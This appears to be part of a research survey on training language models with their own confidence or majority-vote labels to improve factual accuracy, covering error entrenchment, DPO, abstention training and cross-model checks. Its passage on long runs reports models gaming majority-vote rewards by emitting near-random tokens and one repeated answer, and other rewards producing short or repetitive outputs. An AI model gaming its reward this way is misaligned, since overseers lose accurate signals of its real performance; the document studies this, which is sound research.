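Suppose that before training, a model states 20 claims, 12 of them true, so its precision is 60%. It is confident in ten of the claims, and eight of those are true. If training on confidence labels teaches it to state only those ten, its precision rises to 80%. It then makes two errors instead of eight, but it also leaves out four true claims.

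Confident errors were a quarter of the model's errors before training and are now all of them. The two remaining errors were there from the start, so the model has no new misconceptions, but these errors now make up 20% of what a reader sees, up from 10%.

Whether a reader benefits from the training depends on how they used the model before. For a reader who accepted every claim, training halves the share of claims that are wrong. But if a reader asked the model several times and kept only the stable answers, 80% of the claims they kept were already correct, because they were doing by hand what training now does. If that reader sees the higher FActScore and stops checking other sources, they are worse off.

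Training does more harm to later detection. If a detector gives one score to confident claims and a lower one to weak claims, its AUROC on the original 20 claims is 0.71. On the ten that remain it is 0.5, because they all get the same score. A second round of labeling based on the same signal couldn't tell these claims apart either. A developer who saw the AUROC drop might conclude that training had damaged the model's calibration, when it had only removed the easy cases.

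Training could also make the model state its weak claims more consistently instead of dropping them. If the model learned to repeat all 20 claims every time, precision would stay at 60%, but the number of confident errors would rise from two to eight. This would be much worse than dropping the weak claims, and the FActScore wouldn't reflect the increase in confident errors. A developer has to resample the answers after training to tell which outcome occurred.

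### Long runs with moving labels

Majority-vote training works well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, taking a fresh vote among 32 answers each time a problem came up. Accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. On two of the training sets, this peak matched the best results of training on the correct answers.

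On the third and hardest set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Agreement among samples jumped at the same time, because the model had learned to write a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer for every problem, which earns a perfect score from a majority vote.

This is the most extreme form of spread, but it doesn't entrench a misconception, because the model didn't start out with the misconception that every problem had the same answer. It learned a shortcut that earned the same reward as knowledge would. With a fixed set of biographies, the model has less opportunity to learn such a shortcut.

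He et al. tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They compared five rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, including majority vote and self-certainty, and tuned each one separately. The model eventually got worse under nearly all settings, and it collapsed after about 1,000 steps even under the most stable one they found. Rewarding the raw probability of a response made responses too short, while two rewards based on entropy made the model repeat itself. The model degraded most slowly with majority vote and self-certainty.

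They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the entropy rewards. Under greedy decoding, only two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, training just made the model more confident in its original answer. This is the most direct evidence of entrenchment in these studies, though all 25 problems are mathematics.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting model. Under majority-vote training, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps, while a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model received mostly accurate rewards throughout the run.

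Rahman and colleagues ran one of the few tests outside mathematics, using physics, chemistry and biology questions. With majority vote, Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Only models with extra pre-training on mathematics improved under majority vote. Self-certainty also failed on science questions. Science questions mix recall with calculation, so this test is closer to factuality training than competition mathematics is, but it is still not a close match.

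Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that majority-vote labels are wrong much more often on harder problems. They describe a loop in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded, becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. In their results, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from 26% to 95% on the easiest fifth of difficulty levels, but only from 22% to 47% on the hardest. Some of the gain on easy problems may come from learning the expected answer format, since a mathematics model should already solve more than 26% of them.

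For factual questions, obscurity is probably the counterpart of difficulty. If so, the labels would do the most damage on questions about little-known people, where the majority answer is most likely to be wrong and hardest to check against an outside source.

### Why many wrong labels do little harm

A model can improve overall while its labels entrench particular errors. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model only on those. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right and the model was converging on its wrong answers, but its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still rose.

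In another test, they trained the model on each of six problems separately, with mostly wrong rewards, and its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Those two were favorable cases, since they were also the two that the model had learned to solve when trained on them directly.

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the cancellation described earlier, in which a training step adds up the updates from a whole batch of questions, so a question's own label hardly affects its answer. In their first training batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. The combined update still favored the right answer on 82% of them, because the other questions outweighed the wrong label.

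What matters is whether the wrong labels push in the same direction. If $B$ pushes each have length 1 and an average pairwise alignment (cosine) of $\rho$, their sum has length

$$\sqrt{B\,\big(1 + (B-1)\,\rho\big)}$$

In the main model, the pushes from correct labels had an alignment of about 0.022 on questions with a right majority. At that alignment, 1,000 correct labels add up to a push of about 152. Now suppose 300 of the labels are wrong:

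| Alignment among the 300 errors | Length of their sum | Share of the correct push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 11% |
| 0.02 | 46 | 30% |
| 0.10 | 96 | 64% |

Larger batches keep reducing the effect of the errors only when there is no alignment at all. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.0002 to 0.0004 for majority-vote errors before training, about the same as for a random reward.

They also compared the direction of each reward's average update with that of an update based on correct answers, where a score of 1 means the same direction. Majority vote scored 0.997, and Intuitor, the self-certainty reward, scored 0.902. Flipping 31% of the correct labels according to response length lowered the score to −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the correct answers.

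Rahman and colleagues provide independent support from an experiment in which they replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. Making up to 30% of the labels wrong in this way did little harm in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong, but Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate regardless of how many labels were wrong, which suggests it learned the wrong answers as easily as the right ones.

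That test is milder than training on a model's own labels. The labels that Rahman and colleagues left unchanged were all correct, and the researchers had removed every problem that the model failed in all 16 initial attempts. The data therefore excluded consistent errors, which are the most at risk of entrenchment.

The cancellation is incomplete even in mathematics. Wilson and colleagues tracked the gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy, which measures how much weight the model puts on wrong majorities. The gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the run with majority-vote labels but stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10 in the run with correct answers. At the start, the most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of test problems. After 20 updates, it was right on 77.2% with majority-vote training and 84.5% with correct answers. The errors also accumulated slightly faster across steps than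 independent errors would.

### Would errors about facts cancel out?

Factual errors can share a source, and many wrong labels would then push the model in a similar direction. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble with widely held misconceptions. A faulty website may also supply a model with dozens of wrong dates. A model that confuses two cellists may give one of them the other's school, teacher and birthplace. A model with little information about a person may default to the same guess every time, such as a birthplace in the capital city.

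It isn't known how common such shared errors are. Meyer and colleagues describe the trivia errors that models repeated in every sample as "shared misconceptions", but repetition within one question doesn't show that errors on different questions have a common cause. A model could consistently give wrong answers to 100 questions for unrelated reasons, and the wrong labels would then largely cancel out.

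The correct labels may also reinforce one another less than in mathematics, because facts don't share methods the way mathematical problems do. Yang and colleagues found carry-over between facts, which suggests some common signal, but nobody seems to have measured its alignment. If the alignment were 0.002 instead of 0.022, a batch would need about ten times as many questions before the signal stood out from the noise.

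Another problem with confidence labels for long responses is that they favor biographies with fewer obscure details on every prompt. In the tests by Wilson and colleagues, the rewards that favored one kind of response on every prompt were the ones that strayed from the correct direction. Favoring such biographies helps as long as it teaches the model to leave out what it doesn't know. But when it removes true, little-known facts, the damage adds up across prompts instead of canceling out.

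Cancellation also does more to protect other facts than to correct the wrong one. If the model already gives the correct year, 1955, in 40% of samples, a general improvement in recall might make it the most common answer. But labels on other questions can do very little to correct the answer if the model never gives 1955.

Repetition probably explains why Hwang and colleagues observed lock-in even though a question's own label hardly mattered in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. Wilson and colleagues used batches of 256 questions and analyzed only 20 updates, while Hwang and colleagues trained on the same sets of at most 64 questions for up to hundreds of steps. Factuality training falls somewhere in between, because it covers hundreds of people but uses up to 45 pairs from the same ten biographies of each person.

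### One round of DPO or a label that moves

Tian and colleagues labeled their pairs once, before DPO began, so a wrong year can't gain votes during training. Shafayat and colleagues tested fixed labels in reinforcement learning by training against the original model's stored majority answers. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to that with fresh votes.

Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels, taken from a frozen model, produced far less of the useful update. If training on other questions makes the model answer 1955, the correct year, more often than 1953, a fresh vote will give the right label, while a stored label would keep rewarding 1953. The two findings are consistent if updating the labels helps early on, while the model is still improving, and does harm later, once agreement has become easier to raise than accuracy.

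A single round of DPO can still strengthen an error considerably. Suppose each claim's score is the fraction of samples that match it, and two biographies with 20 claims each give different birth years. If 1953 scores 0.6 and the other year scores 0.4, the biography with 1953 gains an advantage of (0.6 − 0.4) / 20 = 0.01 in average score. In the earlier example, differences between the other claims had a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the biography with 1953 would score higher in only about 55% of these pairs.

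A preference of 55% sounds harmless, but $\beta$ is often small. If a preference holds in a share $q$ of pairs and the rest of the difference looks random to the model, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\text{change in log-odds} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $q = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the change is 2.0, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. By coincidence, this is the same factor as in the majority-vote example, so the probability of 1953 would again rise from 0.60 to 0.92. After one pass over the pairs, it would probably still be well below 0.92, but more passes would bring it closer.

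If every pair preferred 1953, the formula would have no finite answer. The loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so only the end of training would limit the damage. Tian and colleagues' question-based labels avoid this particular risk.

A developer who resamples and relabels after each round of DPO loses most of the protection of fixed labels. If each round also uses the latest model as its reference, the process is the one shown in the table of rounds, with 1953 at 0.92, then 0.99, and so on.

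### The missing test on facts

No study appears to have recorded a model's confident factual errors, trained the model on its own factuality labels, and then retested it on the same questions. The results of the factuality experiments show how many errors remain in the responses, but not which ones or how confident the model is in them.

The closest before-and-after comparison comes from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2 on labels it had generated itself, its written answers became less truthful with most kinds of label, but its multiple-choice accuracy rose with all of them. The rise in multiple-choice accuracy counts against broad entrenchment, but it doesn't show what happened to the errors the model was most certain of.

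*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) finds that preference training can turn harmless uncertainty on factual questions into confident hallucinations. It attributes this to unconstrained preference margins, similar to those the DPO loss allows when every pair agrees. This mechanism applies to preference labels from any source, so the finding doesn't show whether a model's own labels make the problem worse.

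A developer could test this directly without much difficulty. They could ask a model several thousand factual questions with known answers, sample each one 100 times, and set aside the questions where the majority answer was wrong. After training the model on its own labels, they could ask those questions again to see whether the wrong answers had become more likely. They could also retest questions the model used to get right, especially about related people and places, to see whether the damage had spread. Training a second copy on retrieval-verified labels would separate the effect of self-made labels from that of preference training in general.

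## Can the labels be made more reliable?

A developer can make these labels less noisy and keep them from drifting during training without any outside information. Errors that the model repeats in every sample are harder to catch because that requires an outside source, such as a second model, a set of known answers or a collection of documents. The more a method relies on such sources, the less its labels depend on the model's own confidence.

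### Frozen scorers and wider gaps

Scoring responses with a frozen copy of the model keeps the labels from drifting during training. In tests by Shafayat and colleagues, fixed labels made majority-vote training more stable. A single round of DPO already uses fixed labels.

Zhao and colleagues found that when training keeps drawing new samples, a frozen scorer is easier to exploit than one that changes during training. A developer who uses reinforcement learning should therefore test the model regularly on a few hundred questions with known answers, and stop training if the scores rise but accuracy doesn't. No study appears to have compared the two kinds of scorer on factual writing.

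Freezing the scorer also preserves every label that was wrong at the start. Some labels are wrong only by chance, and a developer can remove many of these by discarding pairs with similar scores. In the earlier example of biographies with 20 claims each, the label was right in about 63% of the pairs where one response was better. Under the same assumptions, keeping only the quarter of pairs with the widest score gaps raises this to about 76%, and keeping only the top tenth raises it to about 81%.

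The filter removes noise but not shared or repeated errors, since a false claim the model is sure of can itself widen the gap. Wide gaps may also come from pairs where one biography skips the obscure facts, and training on these pairs would strengthen the model's habit of leaving such facts out. The only evidence from training is indirect. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues usually got lower precision when they added closer pairs.

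### Teaching a model to decline

A preference pair always favors one of two answers, even if both are guesses. This is a problem for direct questions, where the model can't switch to a safer topic. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to decline a question instead of guessing.

For each of 2,000 training questions, the model gave one standard answer at a temperature of 0.1 and ten more answers at 1.0 to measure semantic entropy. The training target was "I don't know the answer" if the entropy was above a threshold, and the standard answer otherwise. The model was then trained on these targets without preference pairs.

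A model that declines nearly everything makes few errors, so the team needed a measure that also counts missed answers. For $N$ questions with $C$ correct and $I$ incorrect answers, their accuracy-engagement distance is

$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (N - C)^2}{2N^2}}$$

and lower is better. A model that answers 2,500 questions and gets 70% right scores 0.30. One that answers only ten of them and gets seven right scores 0.71, the same as a model that declines them all.

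The table gives average distances for four ways of choosing which questions to decline. "New datasets" means the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

| Test | Untrained model | Declines if its answer was wrong | Declines if plain entropy is high | Declines if semantic entropy is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence answers, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
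| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
| Sentence answers, new datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, new datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |

Labels based on semantic entropy did better than labels based on the correct answers, possibly because a single answer can be right by luck, and the model then learns to keep guessing on that question. Plain entropy failed on full sentences because it treats every wording as a different answer.

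However, the distance fell by only 4% compared with the untrained model. Tjandra and colleagues report a reduction of up to 30.1% in "hallucination rates", but that figure is the drop in distance from 0.521 with plain entropy to 0.364 with semantic entropy.

The method also used outside help. The team chose the threshold using 500 questions with known answers, and the much larger Llama-3-70B grouped the answers by meaning. When a small language model grouped them instead, the distance for sentence answers was 0.411, worse than with no training. If a model always wrongly gives 1953 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year, the entropy of its answers is zero, so this training teaches it to keep giving that year.

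### Asking a second model

A second model might not share an error that the first makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama-3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6%.

They used this in a detector called a cross-model probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is wrong. One probe reads the activations of the model that wrote the answer. The second model then reads the same question and answer, and another probe reads its activations. The final score is

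$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

where the two $s$ terms are the probes' error scores and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that works best on validation data. The table gives AUROCs for separating self-consistent errors from correct answers when each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Model that answered | Science, own probe | Science, both | Trivia, own probe | Trivia, both |
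|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The second model helped in every case, but much of the improvement over the untrained signals came from the first probe. On Llama's science answers, P(True) reached 0.63, Llama's own probe 0.79 and the combination 0.87. Both probes learned from answers already marked right or wrong, so adding a second model without such answers wouldn't produce these results.

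The size of the probed model also seems to matter more than its independence from the answering model. For Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone reached 0.874, and one on Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family as the answering model, reached 0.869. Probes on the 3-billion-parameter models from both families reached about 0.81. A larger model probably helps mostly because it has learned more facts. If so, the label reflects the larger model's knowledge rather than the smaller one's confidence.

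### How often models share an error

A simpler method, which needs no marked answers, is to accept a claim only if a second model also makes it consistently. If the second model shares 9.6% of the first one's consistent errors, the method accepts about ten in every 100 of them. It also rejects true claims that the second model doesn't make consistently.

Other tests suggest that the overlap can be much larger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Matching wrong answers were more common between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Stronger models may therefore be less useful for checking one another than their accuracy suggests.

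Multiple-choice tests exaggerate how often two models give the same wrong answer. When a question has only three wrong options, both models can easily pick the same one. They are less likely to agree on a wrong birth year when answering freely, because there are dozens of possibilities.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how far agreement on wrong answers exceeded chance across 38 models and ten benchmarks, correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was. They expressed this excess as a share of the largest possible excess. It averaged about 0.14, falling from 0.167 for the pairs of models whose writing was most similar to 0.086 for the least similar pairs. They measured similarity by how much better a compression program did on two models' texts together than separately, after allowing for how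 often each character appeared. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference.

For labeling, though, the uncorrected overlap matters more. If every model repeats the same popular misconception, checking with a second model won't expose it, even if the agreement is no higher than the correction predicts. This overlap varies widely. In four example pairs on a test of hard science questions, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2% to 47% of the comparisons where at least one was wrong. A developer should measure the overlap on a few hundred questions before choosing a second model.

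### Using questions with known answers

Known answers can correct a wrong majority answer. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used known answers to fix mistakes about facts that a model gets right in other settings. In their sample of problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave a wrong final answer 34% of the time. In about two-thirds of those cases, the model got a fact wrong during its reasoning but stated that fact correctly when asked separately.

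Their method scores individual reasoning steps. The model attempts each problem eight times, then judges whether each of the other seven attempts supports a given step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). Attempts with a correct final answer get a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2. Suppose a step gives Ma's birth year as 1953, five attempts with wrong final answers support it, and two with correct final answers contradict it. The score is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, which is negative even though most of the attempts support the step. With equal weights, the score would be positive.

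These scores have only a small effect on training. The main reward depends on the final answer, and a step whose score is one standard deviation above its attempt's average gets 5% more credit. Raising this to 20% lowered accuracy on all four mathematics tests.

On TruthfulQA, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score from 45.9% to 54.5%, and adding the step scores raised it to 55.3%. The share of all answers with context-related factual errors fell from 22.8% in the untrained model to 16.9% in the final model, but ordinary reinforcement learning may account for much of that drop. Hu and colleagues write that the method requires only the model's internal knowledge, but the main reward and the weights both depend on correct answers.

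Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, used known answers to teach models to check themselves before replying. Their method, VeriFY, trains a model on worked examples of this process:

1. The model answers a question, for instance by dating Ma's birth to 1953.
2. It considers a related question, such as how old Ma was in 1962, and answers it without using the first answer. Suppose it says seven.
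3. It answers the original question again with this exchange in view, and now says 1955.
4. The two dates conflict, so it declines to answer. If they had matched, it would have given the date.

The model being trained writes the answers in these examples, while the larger Gemma-3-27B writes the related questions and judges whether the answers conflict. Training could reinforce false statements in the examples, such as "1953", so the team left those passages out of the loss. The passages remain in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to produce them.

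The table gives the percentage of trivia questions that two models answered correctly and incorrectly. They declined the rest.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: correct | Incorrect | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 79.9 | 14.8 |
| Training to decline questions it got wrong | 64.3 | 6.9 | 70.2 | 9.5 |
| Resampling, and declining if answers differ | 74.0 | 11.3 | 58.4 | 2.1 |
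| VeriFY, with false passages in the loss | 70.5 | 6.6 | 73.8 | 10.4 |
| VeriFY, without them | 74.7 | 10.0 | 75.8 | 9.7 |

VeriFY removed more than half of Gemma's errors but reduced correct answers by 2.3 points. Resampling did almost as well on Gemma but made Llama decline to answer far too often.

VeriFY requires the correct answers to tens of thousands of trivia questions, but it still doesn't teach the model to catch its most stubborn errors. The team kept only examples where a right answer stayed the same after the check or a wrong one changed, which excluded every example where a wrong answer stayed the same.

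Another of their tests is relevant to whether one model's confidence can label another's text. When Gemma-2-9B trained on examples written by Qwen2.5-7B, it declined only 1.5% of questions. With examples from the smaller Gemma-2-2B, it declined 16.8%, close to the 15.3% it declined with its own examples. Using Llama-1's confidence to train Llama-2, as Tian and colleagues did, is therefore more defensible than using an unrelated model's confidence.

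### A checklist and a truthfulness scorer

None of these methods addresses the tendency of averaged confidence to reward short responses. Li and colleagues do so with KLCF, the Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework, which rewards a model for stating the true facts it is able to state. The preparation has four steps:

1. The base model answers each training prompt eight times, and another model extracts the claims.
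2. Qwen2.5-72B compares each claim with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages and marks it as supported, refuted or undecided.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist for that prompt. Checklists for the 14-billion-parameter model have 11 claims on average.
4. A copy of the base model trains on the supported and refuted claims to predict whether a claim is true. This copy becomes the truthfulness scorer, similar to the judge in Self-Knowledge Tuning.

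During reinforcement learning, another trained model compares each new response with the checklist. If the response matches $n_+$ items, contradicts $n_-$ and omits $n_0$, the reward is

$$R = \kappa\,\frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_- + n_0} + \gamma\,\frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-} + \mu\, R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\,R_g + R_l + R_f$$

- The first fraction measures recall of the checklist, and the second measures precision on the items that the response addresses.
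- $R_{\text{truth}}$ is the scorer's average rating of all the claims in the response.
- $\kappa$, $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are weights that add up to one.
- $R_g$ is a general quality score from a separate reward model.
- $R_l$ and $R_f$ are penalties for excessive length and wrong formatting.

Suppose the checklist for Yo-Yo Ma says that he is a cellist, was born in Paris, was born in 1955 and graduated from Harvard. Suppose also that the scorer gives the P(True) values from the earlier example. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and without the last three terms, the rewards are:

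| Response | Recall | Precision | Truthfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all four claims true) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| B (wrong birth year, wrong number of siblings) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist" | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Truthfulness alone would favor the one-line biography. The checklist puts response A first.

Li and colleagues call the training retrieval-free, which is true of the reinforcement learning itself. They also describe the reward as free of external knowledge, which is wrong, because the checklist and the scorer's training data both depend on checking claims against Wikipedia. These checks also give KLCF a way to correct repeated errors. If all eight of the base model's answers give the same wrong birth year, 1953, the checklist will have no birth year, but the refuted claim goes into the scorer's training data, so the scorer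 can learn to reject it.

On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, the 14-billion-parameter version of the scorer was right only 83% of the time, compared with 81% for the base model with a few examples in its prompt. The scorer's training also left out undecided claims, which made up nearly a third of the claims from the Wikipedia-based prompts and probably included many of the more obscure ones.

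### What each part of the reward does

To separate the effects, the team trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights. LongWiki recall counts supported claims up to a limit of 32.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 (checklist only) | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 |
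| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7% | 0.695 | 0.490 | 0.748 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 0.434 | 0.679 | 0.642 |
| 0, 0, 1 (truthfulness only) | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 |

The truthfulness reward alone gave the highest FActScore but cut LongWiki recall from 0.66 to 0.37. The checklist alone made answers fuller but hardly more accurate. Combining the reward terms with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 raised the FActScore by 14 points and recall slightly. Without the recall term, LongWiki recall fell to 0.43, even though the reward still included precision on checklist items.

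The scorer stayed frozen throughout training. Its average rating rose from about 0.85 to 0.95, and the Wikipedia-based measures improved as well, so the model doesn't seem to have exploited the scorer. The other reward terms may have helped prevent this.

KLCF doesn't always beat a reward based on live retrieval. Starting from the distilled model, it reached a lower FActScore than retrieval (55.7% against 57.6%) but a higher LongWiki recall (0.663 against 0.472). The KLCF reward can also label pairs for DPO, by picking the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. Training on these pairs gave a FActScore of 54.9%, compared with 53.0% for pairs chosen using FActScore.

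### Marking each step as reliable or unreliable

Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, lets a model consider doubtful facts while it reasons but trains it to leave them out of the answer. This method uses more outside help than the others here. A program splits each reasoning step into claims, checks them with a search engine, and marks the step as reliable if a large enough share of the claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the model's original answer to keep what the reliable steps support and remove or soften the rest. The model trains on about 5,000 of these examples and learns to write the reliability marks itself, so it doesn't need a search engine after training.

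The main measure combines precision with recall up to an expected number of facts. Qwen3-14B's average score over five benchmarks rose from 67.5 to 73.1, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 61.5 to 71.8. With reinforcement learning on a retrieval-based reward instead, the scores were 69.2 and 68.0.

Both the rewritten answers and the reliability marks were necessary in the training data. Qwen3-14B averaged 69.7 when trained on rewritten answers without marks, and 68.0 when trained on the original answers with marks. The model's answers also depend on its reliability marks. When the researchers changed "unreliable" to "reliable" on some steps, the answers got longer, and the opposite change shortened them.

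The three Qwen3 models gave answers that were 56% to 63% shorter after training. Some of the missing text was false or repetitive, but the recall measure doesn't count true facts beyond the expected number, so the scores may not reflect a loss of correct detail.

A developer could mark steps as reliable based on agreement across samples instead of the search results. This would remove the need for documents, but a step would also count as reliable if the model repeated the same error across samples.

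## Do these labels help where no reliable corpus exists?

A confidence label needs no documents, so it should be most useful where good documents are missing. Tian and colleagues developed such labels partly for this reason, since niche domains and less structured tasks may have no reliable text to check against. But nobody appears to have tested the labels in such a domain. The closest evidence suggests that they could help where a model has learned a lot about a subject that has no clean reference text, but would do little where the model has learned hardly anything.

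### Where checking against documents breaks down

If a manufacturer wants a model to answer questions about its own machines, but the manuals are confidential or incomplete, a checker may not have the text it needs to verify the answers. It can have similar trouble with people who appear only in local newspapers, prices that changed last week, or languages with a small Wikipedia. Even when the right page exists, a search may return an article about someone else with the same name.

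Retrieval-verified labels get worse when there are fewer documents to check against. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article alone. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results supported. For models that wrote long answers, measured precision fell by about 20 points, and the ranking of the models changed. Checking against a sparse corpus therefore penalises true details that few people have written about.

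*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with the opposite weakness. A response scores 0 if the retrieved documents contradict it and 1 otherwise. If the documents don't cover the subject, every sample scores 1 and the model has no differences to learn from. The team therefore discarded prompts with fewer than three retrieved documents. This is sensible, but it excludes thinly documented subjects from training, and confidence labels could at least be computed for those.

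### What the experiments tested

Tian and colleagues used 463 well-known people and 295 common medical conditions, all with Wikipedia pages because FActScore needed them. The confidence labels didn't use those pages, so the experiment shows what happens when the labeller can't look anything up. But Llama-1's original training data included Wikipedia. In a domain that really has no corpus, the model may never have been trained on an equivalent text.

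The same limit applies to the later long-form experiments, which also graded their results mostly against Wikipedia or web pages. Measuring factuality automatically requires a reference, so researchers end up testing the method on subjects that have one.

### A missing reference or missing knowledge?

Whether confidence is any use depends on why the documents are missing. The table gives the likely result in four cases:

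| Subject | What the model has probably seen | What a confidence label would do |
|---|---|---|
| A company's internal records | Nothing | Compare one guess with another |
| A post that changed hands last month | The previous holder's name, many times | Favor the outdated name |
| A minor historical figure | A few sentences | Favor leaving out details |
| Repairing an old synthesizer | Years of forum posts that nobody has turned into a manual | Favor advice that the posts agree on |

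The worst case is a post that has changed hands. If the model names the previous holder in every sample, any label that scores the claim itself will rank a response with the right name below one with the old name.

The synthesizer is the best case, because the model has plenty of information about it, while a search would find only scattered posts of uneven quality. The model's confidence might summarise those posts better than any single page does, but using it as a label would also reward a popular myth if enough posts repeated it.

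Labels are less accurate when the model knows little about a topic, for two reasons. Its confidence separates true claims from false ones less well, and its responses differ less in accuracy, which makes the better one harder to identify. If a model gets 65% of its claims right and the label has an AUROC of 0.7, then by the formula for label accuracy given earlier, the label is right about 61% of the time on a typical pair of 20-claim responses. If the model gets only 10% right and the AUROC is 0.6, the label is right 53% of the time.

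### Confidence in specialist medicine

Most studies of confidence in specialist fields are about medicine, and they test error detection rather than training. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each question, mainly from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. All eight answers matched on 746 medical licensing questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

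The team tried two ways to find these errors. The first checks whether the reasons behind the eight matching answers support each other, which requires no documents. The second retrieves evidence against the answer and asks the model again. The model changed wrong answers more often (14.0% to 26.5% of the time) than correct ones (3.3% to 5.5%), but it kept most of its wrong answers, and this second method needs a corpus to search.

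*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) explains why agreement can mislead here. Agreement measures how likely an answer is compared with the model's other answers, which may differ from how likely it is to be correct for the patient. If a patient has only a fever, then flu, a cold and pneumonia should all remain possible, and agreement should be low. But a model trained on far more text about one of them may name it every time. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that when cases became more uncertain, accuracy fell but confidence barely changed, so confident errors increased.

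A field's obscurity does not reliably predict how well a model knows it. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in a clinical study also titled *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on eleven specialties. Llama-3.1-70B answered 92.5% of questions correctly in clinical psychology, which the study counts among the less common specialties, and 75.0% in infectious diseases, a common one. The questions came from different sources, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. In speech-language pathology, no model answered more than 34.5% of the four-option questions correctly. Errors in the answer key may be part of the reason, since models ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters all scored this low.

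Semantic entropy was the best signal overall in these tests, but its reliability varied with the specialty and the type of question. The 3-billion-parameter Llama had the highest AUROC, meaning it ranked answers best, but some of the worst calibration, so a developer who chose a labeller by calibration would have rejected it.

How a developer measures the model's confidence also matters. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B on 2,487 exam questions. The models' stated confidence was above 80% whether their answers were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were higher for correct answers. These models are old, and the stated confidence of some newer ones is much more useful on trivia.

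### Languages, law and company data

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared languages using translated multiple-choice questions. "Low-resource" languages are those with little text available for training.

| Model | Languages | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | High-resource | 46.6% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 | Low-resource | 36.3% | 0.61 |
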